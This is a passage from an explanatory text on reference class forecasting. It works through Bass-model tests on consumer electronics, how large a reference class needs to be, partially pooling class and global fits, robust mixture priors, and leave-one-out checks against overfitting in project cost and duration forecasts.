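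*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) also reports the finding in Batselier's dissertation that reference classes beat the older forecasting methods. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Batselier and Vanhoucke used four classes, ranging from all construction projects to office finishing works, to forecast one construction project. The reference classes were more accurate than the older methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the one being forecast. This agrees with Servranckx and colleagues, but the evidence is four forecasts of the same number, all for one project. Another office project might have had a final cost closer to the average for all construction.

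Flyvbjerg and Budzier use a statistical test to decide how narrow a class should be. In their example, a forecast for a future hydroelectric project, they considered leaving out dams outside Canada. Canadian dams had an average cost overrun of 41%, against 99% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they kept every dam in the class. This rule favours broad classes whenever data are scarce. There were only 19 Canadian dams, and overruns varied so much that a test on so few cases would detect only very large differences.

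The same rule gives the opposite answer for schedules. Canadian dams ran 13% late on average and the others 43%, a significant difference. A forecaster would therefore use the Canadian class and multiply the planned duration by 1.13 instead of 1.43. For a dam with a five-year plan, this changes the forecast from 86 months to 68. But the Canadian class falls just short of the 20 to 30 projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend. Projects similar enough to use for forecasting costs also may not suit durations.

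### The test on consumer electronics

Goodwin and colleagues ran a larger test, on sales of new products. The formula they used is the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969. It divides buyers into innovators, who buy a new product without regard to what others do, and imitators, who become more likely to buy as more people own it. In yearly form:

new buyers this year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

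Here m is the number of people who will ever buy, and Y is the number who had bought by the end of last year. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the share of the remaining market that buys regardless of others. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much existing owners add to that share.

Take a product with a market of 1 million people, p = 0.02 and q = 0.36. In the first year nobody owns it, so 2% of the market buys, or 20,000 people. In the second year Y/m is 0.02, so the share of remaining people who buy rises to 0.02 + 0.36 × 0.02 = 0.0272, and 26,656 of the 980,000 buy. In the third year about 35,000 buy. Sales keep rising until the shrinking pool of people who haven't bought outweighs the growing influence of those who have. In the continuous version of the model, sales peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or 7.6 years for this product.

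Before launch there are no sales to fit, so Goodwin and colleagues took p and q from earlier products. Their database had US sales of 97 kinds of electronic goods launched between 1946 and 2007. They treated products from before the mid-1990s as candidate analogies, using only their sales up to 1995, and later products as targets. After removing products with unusable data, they had 23 analogies, such as fax machines, camcorders and cordless telephones, and 21 targets, such as digital cameras, smartphones and DVD players. They scored the forecasts against 210 yearly sales figures for the targets.

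The three researchers compared products on 13 attributes to find the nearest analogies, including whether the product was portable, whether its main use was entertainment, how many days an average earner had to work to buy it, and when it was launched. They divided each forecast error by the product's average yearly sales, because ordinary percentage errors become very large in the first years, when sales are tiny. One target, personal video recorders, had errors above 100% with nearly every method, so the table gives the averages with and without it.

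| Source of p and q | Average error, all 21 targets | Without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| Average of published values for 13 products | 103.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of published values for 9 products | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| One analogy at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| The nearest analogy | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| The nearest three, weighted | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The nearest five | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Regression on product attributes | 53.8% | 51.0% |
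| All 23 analogies | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| The best analogy, chosen in hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| The target's own sales | 13.7% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement came from averaging. Averaging all 23 analogies instead of using one at random cut the error by 16 points. Using the nearest analogy instead of a random one cut it by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Goodwin and colleagues drew random sets of every size from 1 to 22, a thousand times each, and found that averaging five or six analogies gave most of the gain. They found no strong evidence that the nearest three or five did better than three or five chosen at random.

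The nearest five beat all 23 by 3.7 points when personal video recorders are left out, but the two tie when they are included. The nearest five missed that product by 201.7%, compared with 115.5% for all 23. Across all the targets, the nearest five did better on 15, worse on 5 and the same on one. If the choice made no difference, a split that uneven would come up about one time in 25, though several targets are kinds of digital television and so are not really separate tests. Choosing by similarity probably helped a little on most products but led to an occasional very bad miss. The miss should count, since no forecaster could have known in 1995 which product to leave out.

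The gap between 53% and the 30% for the best analogy is partly luck, so it overstates how much better matching could reduce the error. With 23 curves to choose from after the fact, one will usually come close to the target for no reason that a forecaster could have used beforehand.

Criteria that fit past projects well may not improve forecasts for new ones. The regression explained 84% of the variation in q among the 23 analogies, using five attributes that a stepwise search had picked from twelve. But its forecasts for new products were no better than the plain average, which uses no attributes. Overfitting is one likely cause.

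All of these errors are too low because Goodwin and colleagues took the market size m from a Bass curve fitted to each target's own later sales, assuming that a survey or some other study could supply it exactly. The nearest analogies and the regression had extra hindsight, because they also used m and the number of years of sales on record as attributes. Neither figure would exist at launch. The methods therefore did not benefit quite equally, although Goodwin and colleagues say they did. Using similarity still gained little despite the extra hindsight, so its real value in this test may be smaller than the table suggests.

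### When the whole class is out of date

Part of the remaining error came from a change that no earlier product could have shown. Goodwin and colleagues found that q was higher for products launched after 1995, and put the increase at 0.485. Their regression also lets the effect of a product's sales history differ between the two periods, so 0.485 is the gap only for a product with no sales history. At ten years of data, the average for the target products, the regression gives a q of about 0.36 for the old products and 0.65 for the new ones. With p at 0.02, that brings the sales peak forward from 7.6 years to 5.2. The regression forecasts of q were too low by 0.26 on average, which is close to the gap of about 0.29 at ten years.

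Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet made word of mouth more powerful, and cite other research that credits fast-falling prices. Whatever the cause, averaging more old products would not have helped, because nearly all of them had q values that were too low. Goodwin and colleagues recommend using recent analogies or adjusting q upward for the trend.

Recent analogies have short sales histories. When sales have not yet peaked, the usual fitting method tends to make q too high and p too low. If the first years of sales are missing, the time to the peak can look much too short. Goodwin and colleagues also rejected analogies with fewer than five years of sales. This excludes products that failed early, and they acknowledge that it favours successful ones.

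The published averages did worst, although they too came from consumer electronics. They were older, with average start dates of 1964 and 1974, compared with 1979 for the 23 analogies. Goodwin and colleagues also tested whether p and q differ between product groups, using 54 products in five groups, from agricultural equipment to medical devices, launched between 1815 and 1991. After allowing for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference between the groups. With so few products, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that two products are similar just because they belong to the same industry.

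### How many cases are enough

Forecasters can find several rules for the size of a class, and they rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Rule | Parameter or quantity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 analogies | Average p and q for a new product | Goodwin and colleagues' test on 21 products |
| At least 5 projects | One constant in a software cost model | Recommendation in the model's manual |
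| 20 to 30 projects | Distribution of overruns | Recommendation by Flyvbjerg and Budzier |

The software model, COCOMO II, estimates the person-months a program will take from its size, multipliers for things like the team's skill, and a constant A. Its manual, by the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000), recommends calibrating A on at least five of an organisation's own projects. The forecaster divides each project's actual effort by what the formula gives without A, then sets A to the geometric mean of the ratios. In the manual's example, eight projects move A from the general value of 2.94 to a local value of 2.62, which lowers every estimate by 11%. This replaces a global fit with a class fit. The manual refers to studies in which local calibration made the model significantly more accurate, but it offers no test of the five-project minimum.

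Five projects would have been enough in that example, because any five of the eight give an A between about 2.5 and 2.8. But those eight projects are very consistent, and real projects often aren't. Menzies, Williams and colleagues (2008), in *Accurate Estimates Without Calibration?*, describe an experiment on 93 NASA projects with an older version of the model. The experiment left out ten projects at random, fitted two constants to the other 83, and repeated this 300 times. The constants varied widely between repeats, and in a related run of 20 repeats some estimates were wrong by nearly 500%.

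The instability of the two constants is probably less serious than it looks. One multiplies the estimate and the other is the exponent on program size, so a high value of one can offset a low value of the other and leave most forecasts about the same. This offsetting is a good reason to fit only one constant when cases are few. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) similarly describes local calibration as reducing a model of 23 variables to two, and says that approximate methods can work with a handful of projects.

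Flyvbjerg and Budzier give no test for their figure of 20 to 30 either, but they have a reason to ask for more cases. They want the whole distribution of overruns, so that a sponsor can choose how much risk to accept. An uplift that leaves a 20% chance of going over budget depends on the worst fifth of the class, which is one project in a class of five and five projects in a class of 25. An average uses every case, so it becomes stable with fewer cases.

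Of these numbers, only Goodwin and colleagues' five or six has a published test behind it, but it applies narrowly. They had already excluded unusual products and drew their random sets from 23 that were all consumer electronics from the same country and database. Averaging five or six cases was enough within that class, but it would not be enough for a mixed list of dams, roads and data centres. The number also doesn't carry over to parameters that vary more from case to case, because the benefit of adding a case depends on how noisy each one is.

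### Weighting cases by similarity

A forecaster who doesn't want a strict cutoff for the reference class can keep more cases and give the most similar ones more weight. For example, if three data centres have multipliers of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an average of 1.25, compared with 1.3 when all three are weighted equally.

In 2012, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed similarity-based forecasting, which weights past projects by how similar experts judge them to be to the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues report that it beat regression models in experiments, but they class it among several promising combinations without concrete evidence that they work. Zarghami (2023) replaced expert judgement with a formula that measures how much past projects differ from the new one in cost, duration and scope, and used it to remove outliers. Forecasters should use planned costs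 and durations in such a formula, because using actual ones would remove projects partly because they overran. A third version, by Zani, Adey and Carroll (2024), gave more accurate forecasts than equal weights in a simulated application, but Cantarelli and colleagues advise caution until there are wider tests.

Weighting also uses up cases. If every case is equally noisy, a weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average of this many cases:

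effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Goodwin and colleagues weighted their nearest three cases 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which is equivalent to using 2.7 equally weighted cases, close to the full three. Five cases weighted 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are equivalent to only 2.5. A forecaster who uses weights that steep is relying mostly on one analogy, and single analogies did badly in the electronics test even when they were the nearest.

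## When a class fit beats a global fit, and how to blend the two

Estimating a parameter from a small class makes it imprecise, but broadening the class fits it to the wrong kind of project. Both problems increase squared error, so the forecaster can compare them directly.

### The break-even size

The comparison is simplest with the natural logarithm of the duration multiplier. In logs, a project that takes twice its planned time and one that takes half its planned time are equally far from the plan, and a site like the one in New Jersey pulls the average up less. Averaging the logs and converting back gives the geometric mean.

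Suppose a class has n past projects whose log multipliers vary around the class mean with variance v. The average of n independent cases misses the true class mean by a squared error of v/n, on average, and this is the error of the class fit. A global fit from thousands of projects has almost no sampling error, but it estimates the mean of all projects. If the class mean lies a distance d from the global mean, the squared error of the global fit is d². The class fit wins when v/n is smaller than d², or

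n > v / d²

If v = 0.16, the standard deviation is 0.4, so about two thirds of the projects fall within a factor of 1.5 of the class's typical multiplier. If that multiplier and the one for projects in general differ by a factor of 1.22 (d = 0.2), the break-even size is 0.16/0.04 = 4 cases. The table gives the smallest class size at which the class fit beats the global fit for other values of d, and for a more uniform class with v = 0.04.

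| Ratio between class and global multiplier | Cases needed if v = 0.16 | Cases needed if v = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 68 | 17 |
| 1.1 | 18 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

No single minimum size is right for every class. With v = 0.16, the usual minimum of 20 to 30 projects would suit a class whose average multiplier differs from everyone else's by 8 or 9%. If the difference is 50%, the class is worth using with just one case, though the spread can't be estimated from one case.

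The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but five data centres that all waited for transformers during the same shortage are not independent. Suppose a quarter of v comes from a shock that affected all the past cases but will not affect the new project. The class average then has a squared error of at least 0.04 however many cases it includes, so with d = 0.2 it never beats the global fit.

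### Hong Kong roads and roads elsewhere

The formula can be applied to real projects using data from the Hong Kong study. For estimates made at the earliest stage, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average cost overrun of 11% on the local roads and 20% on the 863 projects in their international database. The local overruns had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so the break-even size is 38²/9², or about 18. The local class for this estimate had 18 projects. The average schedule overruns were 58% locally and 38% internationally, with a local standard deviation of 103 points. The break-even size for schedules is therefore about 27, but the researchers had early schedule estimates for at most 22 local projects.

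These calculations still favor the local class too much, because they treat the observed gap as the true one. The average of 18 projects with a standard deviation of 38 points has a standard error of 9 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 if Hong Kong were no different from elsewhere. Sampling error inflates the observed d² by v/n on average. After subtracting that, the class fit should beat the global fit only if the observed gap is more than about 1.4 standard errors. The Hong Kong gaps are smaller, at 1.0 standard errors for cost and 0.9 for schedule.

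The individual overruns support the same conclusion. Forecasting each of the 18 from the average of the other 17 gives a typical (root mean square) error of 39.5 percentage points, while using the international 20% for all of them gives 38.5. The difference is tiny, as expected so close to break-even.

The rule that Flyvbjerg and Budzier applied to Canadian dams uses a significance test, which usually requires a gap of about 2 standard errors. The narrow class probably already forecasts better when the gap is between 1.4 and 2 standard errors, so the rule keeps the broad class somewhat too long.

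Other differences, which the averages don't show, support treating Hong Kong separately. Local projects went over budget less often (7 in 10, against 9 in 10 elsewhere), a statistically significant difference. They also took 8.9 years on average, against 5.5 elsewhere, and generally spent more than half of that time before construction began. These differences give a planner some reason to think the schedule gap is real, even though 22 projects are too few to establish it.

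### Blending the two fits

The forecaster doesn't have to choose one fit and discard the other. Partial pooling sets the parameter between them:

blend = w × class fit + (1 − w) × global fit

Sampling error in the class fit now counts only in proportion to w, and the gap between class and global means only in proportion to 1 − w. Since the forecaster doesn't know the gap for this particular class, the formula uses B, the variance of class means around the global mean, which is the average d² over many classes. The expected squared error is

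w² × v/n + (1 − w)² × B

and setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = B / (B + v/n)

The class gets more weight if it has many cases, if its cases agree with each other, or if classes in general differ a lot. At this weight the squared error is (B × v/n) / (B + v/n), which is always lower than both B and v/n.

In this example, v is still 0.16, of which 0.12 comes from real differences between projects and 0.04 from errors in measuring them, such as approximate start dates. If B = 0.04 and n = 4, the class fit has a squared error of 0.16/4 = 0.04, and so does the global fit. Each therefore gets a weight of one half, and the blend's squared error is 0.02. If the typical multiplier is 1.20 for four similar data centres and 1.45 for all construction projects, the blend is 1.32. The forecast for a 24-month plan is then 31.7 months, compared with 28.8 from the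 class fit alone and 34.8 from the global fit.

Blending halves the fit's squared error but reduces the typical forecast error by only about 6%, because the new data centre will also deviate from its own class. That deviation has a variance of 0.12, whichever fit is used. (The 0.04 of measurement error is excluded because errors in dating the project don't change how long it takes.) The total squared error is therefore 0.16 for either pure fit and 0.14 for the blend, and taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.40 and 0.37.

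| Cases in the class | Weight on the class | Total squared error, class fit | Global fit | Blend | Gain in typical error over the better pure fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.140 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.131 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.160 | 0.126 | under 1% |

Blending helps most at the break-even size, where the choice between the two fits is hardest. Elsewhere it mainly protects against picking the wrong fit. For example, a forecaster who trusts a class with only one case has a typical error about a third larger than the global fit's. The table also implies that even a forecaster who knew the class mean exactly would have a typical error only 13% below the global fit's.

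The same method works for a parameter that can't be observed directly in any single project, such as the smoothing parameter b. The forecaster replaces v/n with the squared uncertainty of the class fit, and can estimate it by refitting b on random resamples of the class.

### Estimating how much classes differ

The weight depends on B, which is usually the hardest of these numbers to get. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) lists Bass coefficients for 32 consumer durables, which is enough to try estimating it. The average coefficient of imitation, q, is 0.245 for major appliances, 0.237 for housewares, 0.343 for electronics and 0.276 overall.

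Within these groups, q has a variance v of about 0.021, and each group has about 11 products, so v/n is roughly 0.0020. The three group averages have a variance of 0.0035. Sampling error would account for 0.0020 of that, which leaves B at about 0.0015. The weight on the class is then 0.0015/0.0035, or about 0.44, and the blended q for a new electronic product is about 0.31. If p equals the electronics average of 0.0052, sales peak 12.0 years after launch with the class value of q, 14.1 with the global value and 13.1 with the blend.

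If the groups did not really differ, their averages would still be this far apart about one time in five. A forecaster relying on a significance test would therefore use the global value, whereas partial pooling moves the estimate almost halfway from the global value to the class value. Part of the gap may reflect launch date rather than product type, because the electronic products were mostly launched later and q was higher for later launches.

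Three classes are very few for estimating a variance. Suppose the true B equals v/n, so the right weight is one half. An estimate made from three classes by the same subtraction will be zero or negative about 39% of the time, and the forecaster will then ignore the class. This happens 26% of the time with five classes and less than 5% of the time with twenty.

Bayesian statisticians deal with this by putting a prior on the spread between classes, meaning a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. A common choice is the half-normal, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small spreads and makes very large ones improbable. The forecaster then averages over the spreads that remain plausible after seeing the data. Because that average includes spreads above zero, the class keeps some weight.

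The software package *bayprior* (2026) includes a clinical-trial example with only three earlier control groups (patients who did not get the new treatment). With a half-normal prior of scale 1 on the spread between trials, the predicted rate for a new control group is about 30%, with a 95% range from 18% to 45%. The package also keeps the full range of plausible spreads for its report, so a reviewer can see how much the analysis assumed trials differ.

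With so few classes, the prior's scale strongly affects the answer. A scale of 1 would be too wide for log duration multipliers because it implies that classes typically differ from the global mean by a factor of about two. A scale of 0.3 puts the prior's median near 0.2, which corresponds to the B of 0.04 used above.

A poor guess of B adds little error to the blend. In the example with four cases, a forecaster who thinks B is 0.01 gives the class a weight of 0.2, and one who thinks it is 0.16 gives it 0.8. Both end up with a total squared error of 0.147, so their typical error is only 2.5% above that of the best blend and still lower than that of either pure fit.

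A badly chosen global set can do more harm. *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* (2024) describes how, when earlier trials are few and mixed, the estimate for a new trial moves towards an overall mean that the unsuitable trials have distorted. One remedy is a model that sorts the earlier trials into clusters and borrows mainly from those that match the new one. For a data centre, a simpler precaution is to exclude from the global set any projects that nobody would accept as even a distant comparison, perhaps hydroelectric dams.

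### One shared value for 53 technologies

Some parameters take so much data to estimate that only a global fit is practical. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) forecasts the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and Japanese beer. In its model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend, plus a random shock, plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock.

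Farmer and Lafond fitted the trend and the size of the surprises separately for each technology, but used a single value of θ for all of them. The cost records were often only 15 or 20 years long, and most of the tests used just five yearly changes for each forecast. Separate estimates of θ ranged from −1 to 1, with eight of the 53 at those extremes. They call their choice a "classic bias-variance trade-off" because a shared value is wrong for most technologies, but less harmful than separate values that are mostly noise. They also say they would be surprised if the true θ did not vary between technologies.

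The pooling formula gives a reason to weight the parameters differently. Trends vary widely, from a fall in log cost of 0.84 a year for DNA sequencing to 0.02 for milk, so B is large and each technology's own record should get most of the weight in estimating its trend. A short record gives such a noisy estimate of θ, however, that this estimate should get a weight close to zero.

A global fit also depends on what the forecaster fits it to. Farmer and Lafond got θ = 0.25 by averaging the separate estimates, and 0.63 by choosing the value that best matched the size of the errors in over 6,000 test forecasts. Only 0.63 passed their test against the observed distribution of errors. In their method, θ changes only the range around the central forecast. They put the chance that the 2030 price of solar modules would be at or above the 2013 price at about 5%. Their formula would give about 3% with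 θ = 0.25, and about 1% with no carry-over.

This is good evidence that a shared parameter can produce realistic ranges from short histories. It is weaker evidence against class fits, because all three values compared were shared and none was fitted to a single class such as chemicals or computer hardware.

### Tests on new products

Marketing researchers have blended data from earlier products with a new product's own sales since at least 1990. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann's *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (1990) pooled 213 fitted adoption curves from 15 articles and gave a Bayesian scheme for combining the pooled results with new data. Lenk and Rao's *New Models from Old* (1990) built partial pooling into the Bass model itself. One distribution describes how the coefficients vary between products, and a second, which plays the role of the prior on B, describes how uncertain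 that variation is. The forecast comes entirely from the earlier products before launch and moves towards the new product's own curve as sales arrive.

Lenk and Rao deliberately used dissimilar products, so their method blends a global fit with the new product's own data. They report useful early forecasts, whereas other methods had to wait until sales growth had begun to slow. Their abstract includes no error figures and no comparison between the dissimilar products and a closer class.

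Kohli and colleagues give figures for 32 durables. They used the first 4, 6 or 8 years of each product's sales to forecast how many buyers it would have reached 1, 2 and 3 years later. Some forecasts used only the product's own sales, some used only a prior from the other information, and some combined the two.

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales | 34.3% |
| Prior from product category and launch year | 37.8% |
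| That prior combined with own sales | 33.1% |
| Prior that also uses incubation time | 31.5% |
| That prior combined with own sales | 26.1% |

Incubation time is the number of years between the last patent before launch and the first substantial sales. It averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero for the electric knife to 23 for the dishwasher. Products with longer incubation times tended to take longer to reach their peak.

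Adding the category and launch year to a product's own sales reduced the error by only 1.2 points. Adding incubation time as well reduced it by 8.2 points. The arithmetic in the table before last suggests that incubation time helped more because it varies between projects in the same class and is known in advance, so it can capture differences that a class average misses. For a data centre, such a feature might be whether the developer already has its transformers, and using it could improve the forecast more than choosing a better class.

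The 26.1% is probably somewhat too good. Kohli and colleagues describe fitting regressions to all 32 products and keeping the significant predictors, but they do not mention removing the product being forecast. If they did not remove it, the prior was partly based on the outcome it was used to predict. They also studied only successful products.

Ramírez-Hassan and Montoya-Blandón (2020), in *Forecasting from others' experience*, applied a similar approach to room air conditioners, BlackBerry devices and compressed natural gas. Their forecasts beat the alternatives when there was little or no sales history, which is when the pooling formula would predict the largest benefit. Three products are a small test, although simulations gave the same result. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) reports that Guo and colleagues outperformed plain Bayesian updating on new products by averaging several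 Bayesian models and adding an exponential-smoothing component that adapts to recent changes.

### Adding the project's own progress

Once work on a data centre has begun, its own progress becomes a third source of information, after the class and the global set. It is the only one of the three that shows how the site differs from its class, so it alone can reduce the 0.12.

The weight has the same form as before. Let V be the squared error of the blended forecast, here 0.14, and let s be the squared error of forecasts that extrapolate from progress at this stage. If the two errors are independent,

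weight on progress = V / (V + s)

Suppose the site has kept exactly to its plan, so the multiplier estimated from its progress is 1.0, while the blend of class and global fits is 1.32. Early on, s might be 0.28. Progress then gets a weight of one third, and the forecast for the 24-month plan is about 29 months. Later, when s has fallen to 0.07, the weight is two thirds and the forecast is about 26 months. The typical error drops from 0.37 to 0.31 with the early reading and to 0.22 with the later one. The early reading improves the forecast by 18%, three times as much as blending the class and global fits did.

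The forecaster can estimate s from completed projects by extrapolating each one from the same stage and measuring how far the result missed. This is a more formal version of the correction Kahneman and Tversky suggested. This method requires the same progress records as fitting b, plus a check for bias, since early phases may run faster than later ones, as they did at Abilene.

Caron and Ruggeri (2016), in *Project Management in the Oil & Gas Industry*, tested this combination on three projects, one subsea, one on an offshore platform and one onshore. They took the prior from a cluster of similar past projects and updated it with the project's overrun so far, divided by the share of work completed. For example, if a project is a quarter finished and has overrun by 5% of its total budget, this calculation projects a 20% overrun. They note that a typical engineering company will struggle to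 find more than five similar projects, so the prior can't be very precise.

Their published cost forecasts give these average errors at three points in each project's life:

| Share of work completed | Class combined with progress | Past cost performance continues | Remaining work goes to budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 20% | 11% | 34% | 19% |
| 59 to 68% | 8% | 26% | 22% |
| 81 to 90% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

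Adding the class helped most in the first two stages and made no difference near the end, when the project's own record was enough. Early results varied a lot between projects. On the undersea project, the combined forecast at 12% completion was 509 million, against an actual cost of 523 million, while extrapolating from progress alone gave 218 million. On the offshore platform, the combined forecast at 7% completion was 103 million, the worst of the three forecasts, against an actual cost of 89 million.

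The original budgets missed the final costs by 15% on average, so the combined forecasts at the first checkpoint were only modestly better than the budgets. Correcting the budgets by the class's average overrun might have done just as well at that stage, but no comparison with this class-only forecast is given.

### When the project contradicts its class

Weighted averages can work poorly if the class was a bad choice, because the weights in the formulas above depend on how precise each source is, not on whether the sources agree. A class of very consistent projects therefore keeps its large weight even when the new project is plainly behaving differently.

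Clinical statisticians face this problem when they use control groups from earlier trials to save on patients in a new one. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from the US drug regulator, includes such borrowing among its examples. If the earlier patients were different, borrowing can make a useless drug look effective. One widely used safeguard is the robust mixture prior, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014:

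prior = w × distribution from earlier data + (1 − w) × vague distribution

The vague part is a fallback in case the earlier data turn out to be irrelevant. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the two parts as rival models, one for borrowing and one for ignoring the past, and the weight on the fallback as the analyst's scepticism. When new data arrive, each part's weight changes according to how well it predicted them:

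new w = w × C / (w × C + (1 − w) × R)

Here C is the probability density of the new data under the class, and R is their density under the fallback.

Suppose the class is sites by one experienced developer, with multipliers close to 1.1 (a standard deviation of 0.1 in logs). The fallback covers construction in general, centred on 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster starts with w = 0.8, and estimates from the new site's progress have a standard deviation of 0.15.

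| Multiplier suggested by progress | Weight left on the class | Forecast multiplier without the fallback | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 93% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.3 | 89% | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 1.6 | 58% | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| 2.0 | 5% | 1.32 | 1.91 |

The fallback hardly changes the forecast when the site behaves roughly like its class. If the site's progress indicates a multiplier of 2.0, the class loses nearly all its weight and the forecast for a 24-month plan rises from 32 months to 46.

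Making the fallback as vague as possible has the opposite of the intended effect, because a very wide distribution spreads its probability over absurd values and gives little to any particular result. If the fallback's standard deviation were 5 instead of 0.5, a site whose progress suggested 1.6 would leave 93% of the weight on the class, up from the initial 80%. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) discusses this effect, known as Lindley's paradox. A common remedy is to give the fallback only as much information as one observation would provide.

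Weru and colleagues varied the fallback's weight, centre, width and shape in trials with normally distributed outcomes, and found that all four strongly affected the results. The centre mattered more than people had recognised. They also warn that if the combined distribution has two separate peaks, the conflict between old and new data is unresolved. In the example, a site at 1.6 is in roughly this position. The class gives about 1.23 and the fallback about 1.59, and neither supports the compromise of 1.37. A forecaster would do better to report both values and find out why the site is late.

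No setting is best in every case. Discounting the class quickly protects against a bad class but throws away good information when a normal project has a bad few months. Early progress is noisy, so a forecaster using a mixture should avoid making s too small, or ordinary delays will look like evidence that the class is wrong.

Caron and Ruggeri use the same approach in a fuller model, whose prior mixes a distribution from similar past projects with one from the project's experts. As the project advances, the weight shifts towards whichever distribution better predicted its progress. On their three projects, the mean squared error was 0.012 for cost and 0.009 for duration, compared with 0.168 and 0.036 for the standard method of extrapolating from progress. Caron and Ruggeri describe both errors as ten times lower, but by their figures the cost error was about 14 times lower and the duration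 error 4 times lower. Some of the improvement must come from the experts, but three projects are too few to tell how much.

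## Testing whether the gain is real and stating the uncertainty

A parameter fitted to a class of projects looks more accurate than it is when tested on those same projects. This happened with the smoothing parameter fitted to three projects, and it also happens with a duration multiplier.

### Leaving one project out

Suppose five similar projects have duration multipliers of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.4, and projects of other kinds give a global value of 1.35. The class median is 1.3. Its mean absolute error on the five multipliers is 0.32, compared with 0.33 for the global value. This difference is not evidence that the class median forecasts better, because the median of a set of numbers has the smallest possible mean absolute error on those numbers. It would have matched or beaten any outside value, even the correct one.

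A leave-one-out test takes away this advantage by forecasting each project from the other four.

| Project left out | Median of the other four | Error of the class median | Error of the global value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 | 1.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2.4 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Average | | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The global value's error stays at 0.33 because that value was set without using any of the five projects. The class median's error rises to 0.39, so an apparent gain of 0.01 becomes a loss of 0.06.

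For class averages scored by squared error, we can calculate how much testing on the same projects understates the error. If projects vary around their class mean with variance v, the average of n projects has an expected squared error of (1 − 1/n) × v on those projects and (1 + 1/n) × v on a new one. With five projects, these are 0.8v and 1.2v, so the real error is 50% larger than the apparent one. With 25, it is only about 8% larger. The leave-one-out test gives 1.25v for five projects, which is slightly too high because each forecast uses four projects and the final one will use five. *Cross-validation* (2021) describes the same slight overestimate in a more elaborate version of the test.

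The test is fair, but with five cases it is very noisy. When it compares averages by squared error, it favours the class if the class average lies more than 1.5 standard errors from the global value. With large classes the threshold falls to about 1.4, the figure from the Hong Kong comparison. If log multipliers are normally distributed and the class is really no different from other projects, a test on five cases will still favour the class about 21% of the time. The test can also miss a real difference. If the class really takes 43% longer against plan than projects in general, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in logs, the test still picks the global value about 30% of the time. That gap is twice the size at which a class of five starts to forecast better than the global value.

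The loss of 0.06 is a reason not to believe the gain is real, but only weak evidence that the global value is better. A forecaster with five cases would do better to blend the two values than to use this test to choose between them.

### One hundred pairs on eight projects

The same danger exists in published work. Martens and Vanhoucke used two smoothing parameters, one for ordinary periods and one for periods just after a corrective action. They tried ten values of each on their eight projects, giving 100 pairs. The best pair was 0.1 for ordinary periods and 0.7 after a corrective action, and they recommended it from the middle of a project onwards.

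They compared this pair with single-parameter smoothing and with standard forecasts from earned duration management, which is related to earned value management but measures progress in planned working time instead of money.

| Stage of the project | Error compared with standard forecasts | Error compared with one smoothing parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% complete | All methods poor, averaging about 20% | All methods poor, averaging about 20% |
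| 30 to 70% complete | More than 50% lower | 30% lower |
| Over 70% complete | 10% lower | 10% lower |
| Whole project | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |

The slight gain over the whole project means very little. Ten of the 100 pairs have the same value in both places, which makes them ordinary smoothing with one parameter. If the search and the comparison both use the same overall error, the best of the 100 pairs can't do worse than the best of those ten on the same projects, even if corrective actions make no difference to the right value.

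The 30% gain in the middle stage is more interesting because Martens and Vanhoucke had good reason to expect it. Older progress is a poor guide after a corrective action, and their value of 0.1 fits the 2017 results. Testing 100 pairs also gave them fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky result, because neighbouring pairs give almost the same forecasts. But they recommended standard forecasts for the early stage and the new pair for the rest after seeing which did better in each stage, so that choice was also fitted to the same eight projects. The value of 0.7 is probably the least certain part of the result, since it applies only in periods that follow a corrective action.

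The conference paper doesn't describe a test on projects left out of the search. The abstract of the journal version, *Integrating Corrective Actions in Project Time Forecasting Using Exponential Smoothing* (2020), doesn't mention one either, although an abstract could easily omit it. The abstract reports better accuracy on the eight projects, especially in the middle and late phases, and sorts the corrective actions into six categories. Giving each category its own smoothing value would make the overfitting worse.

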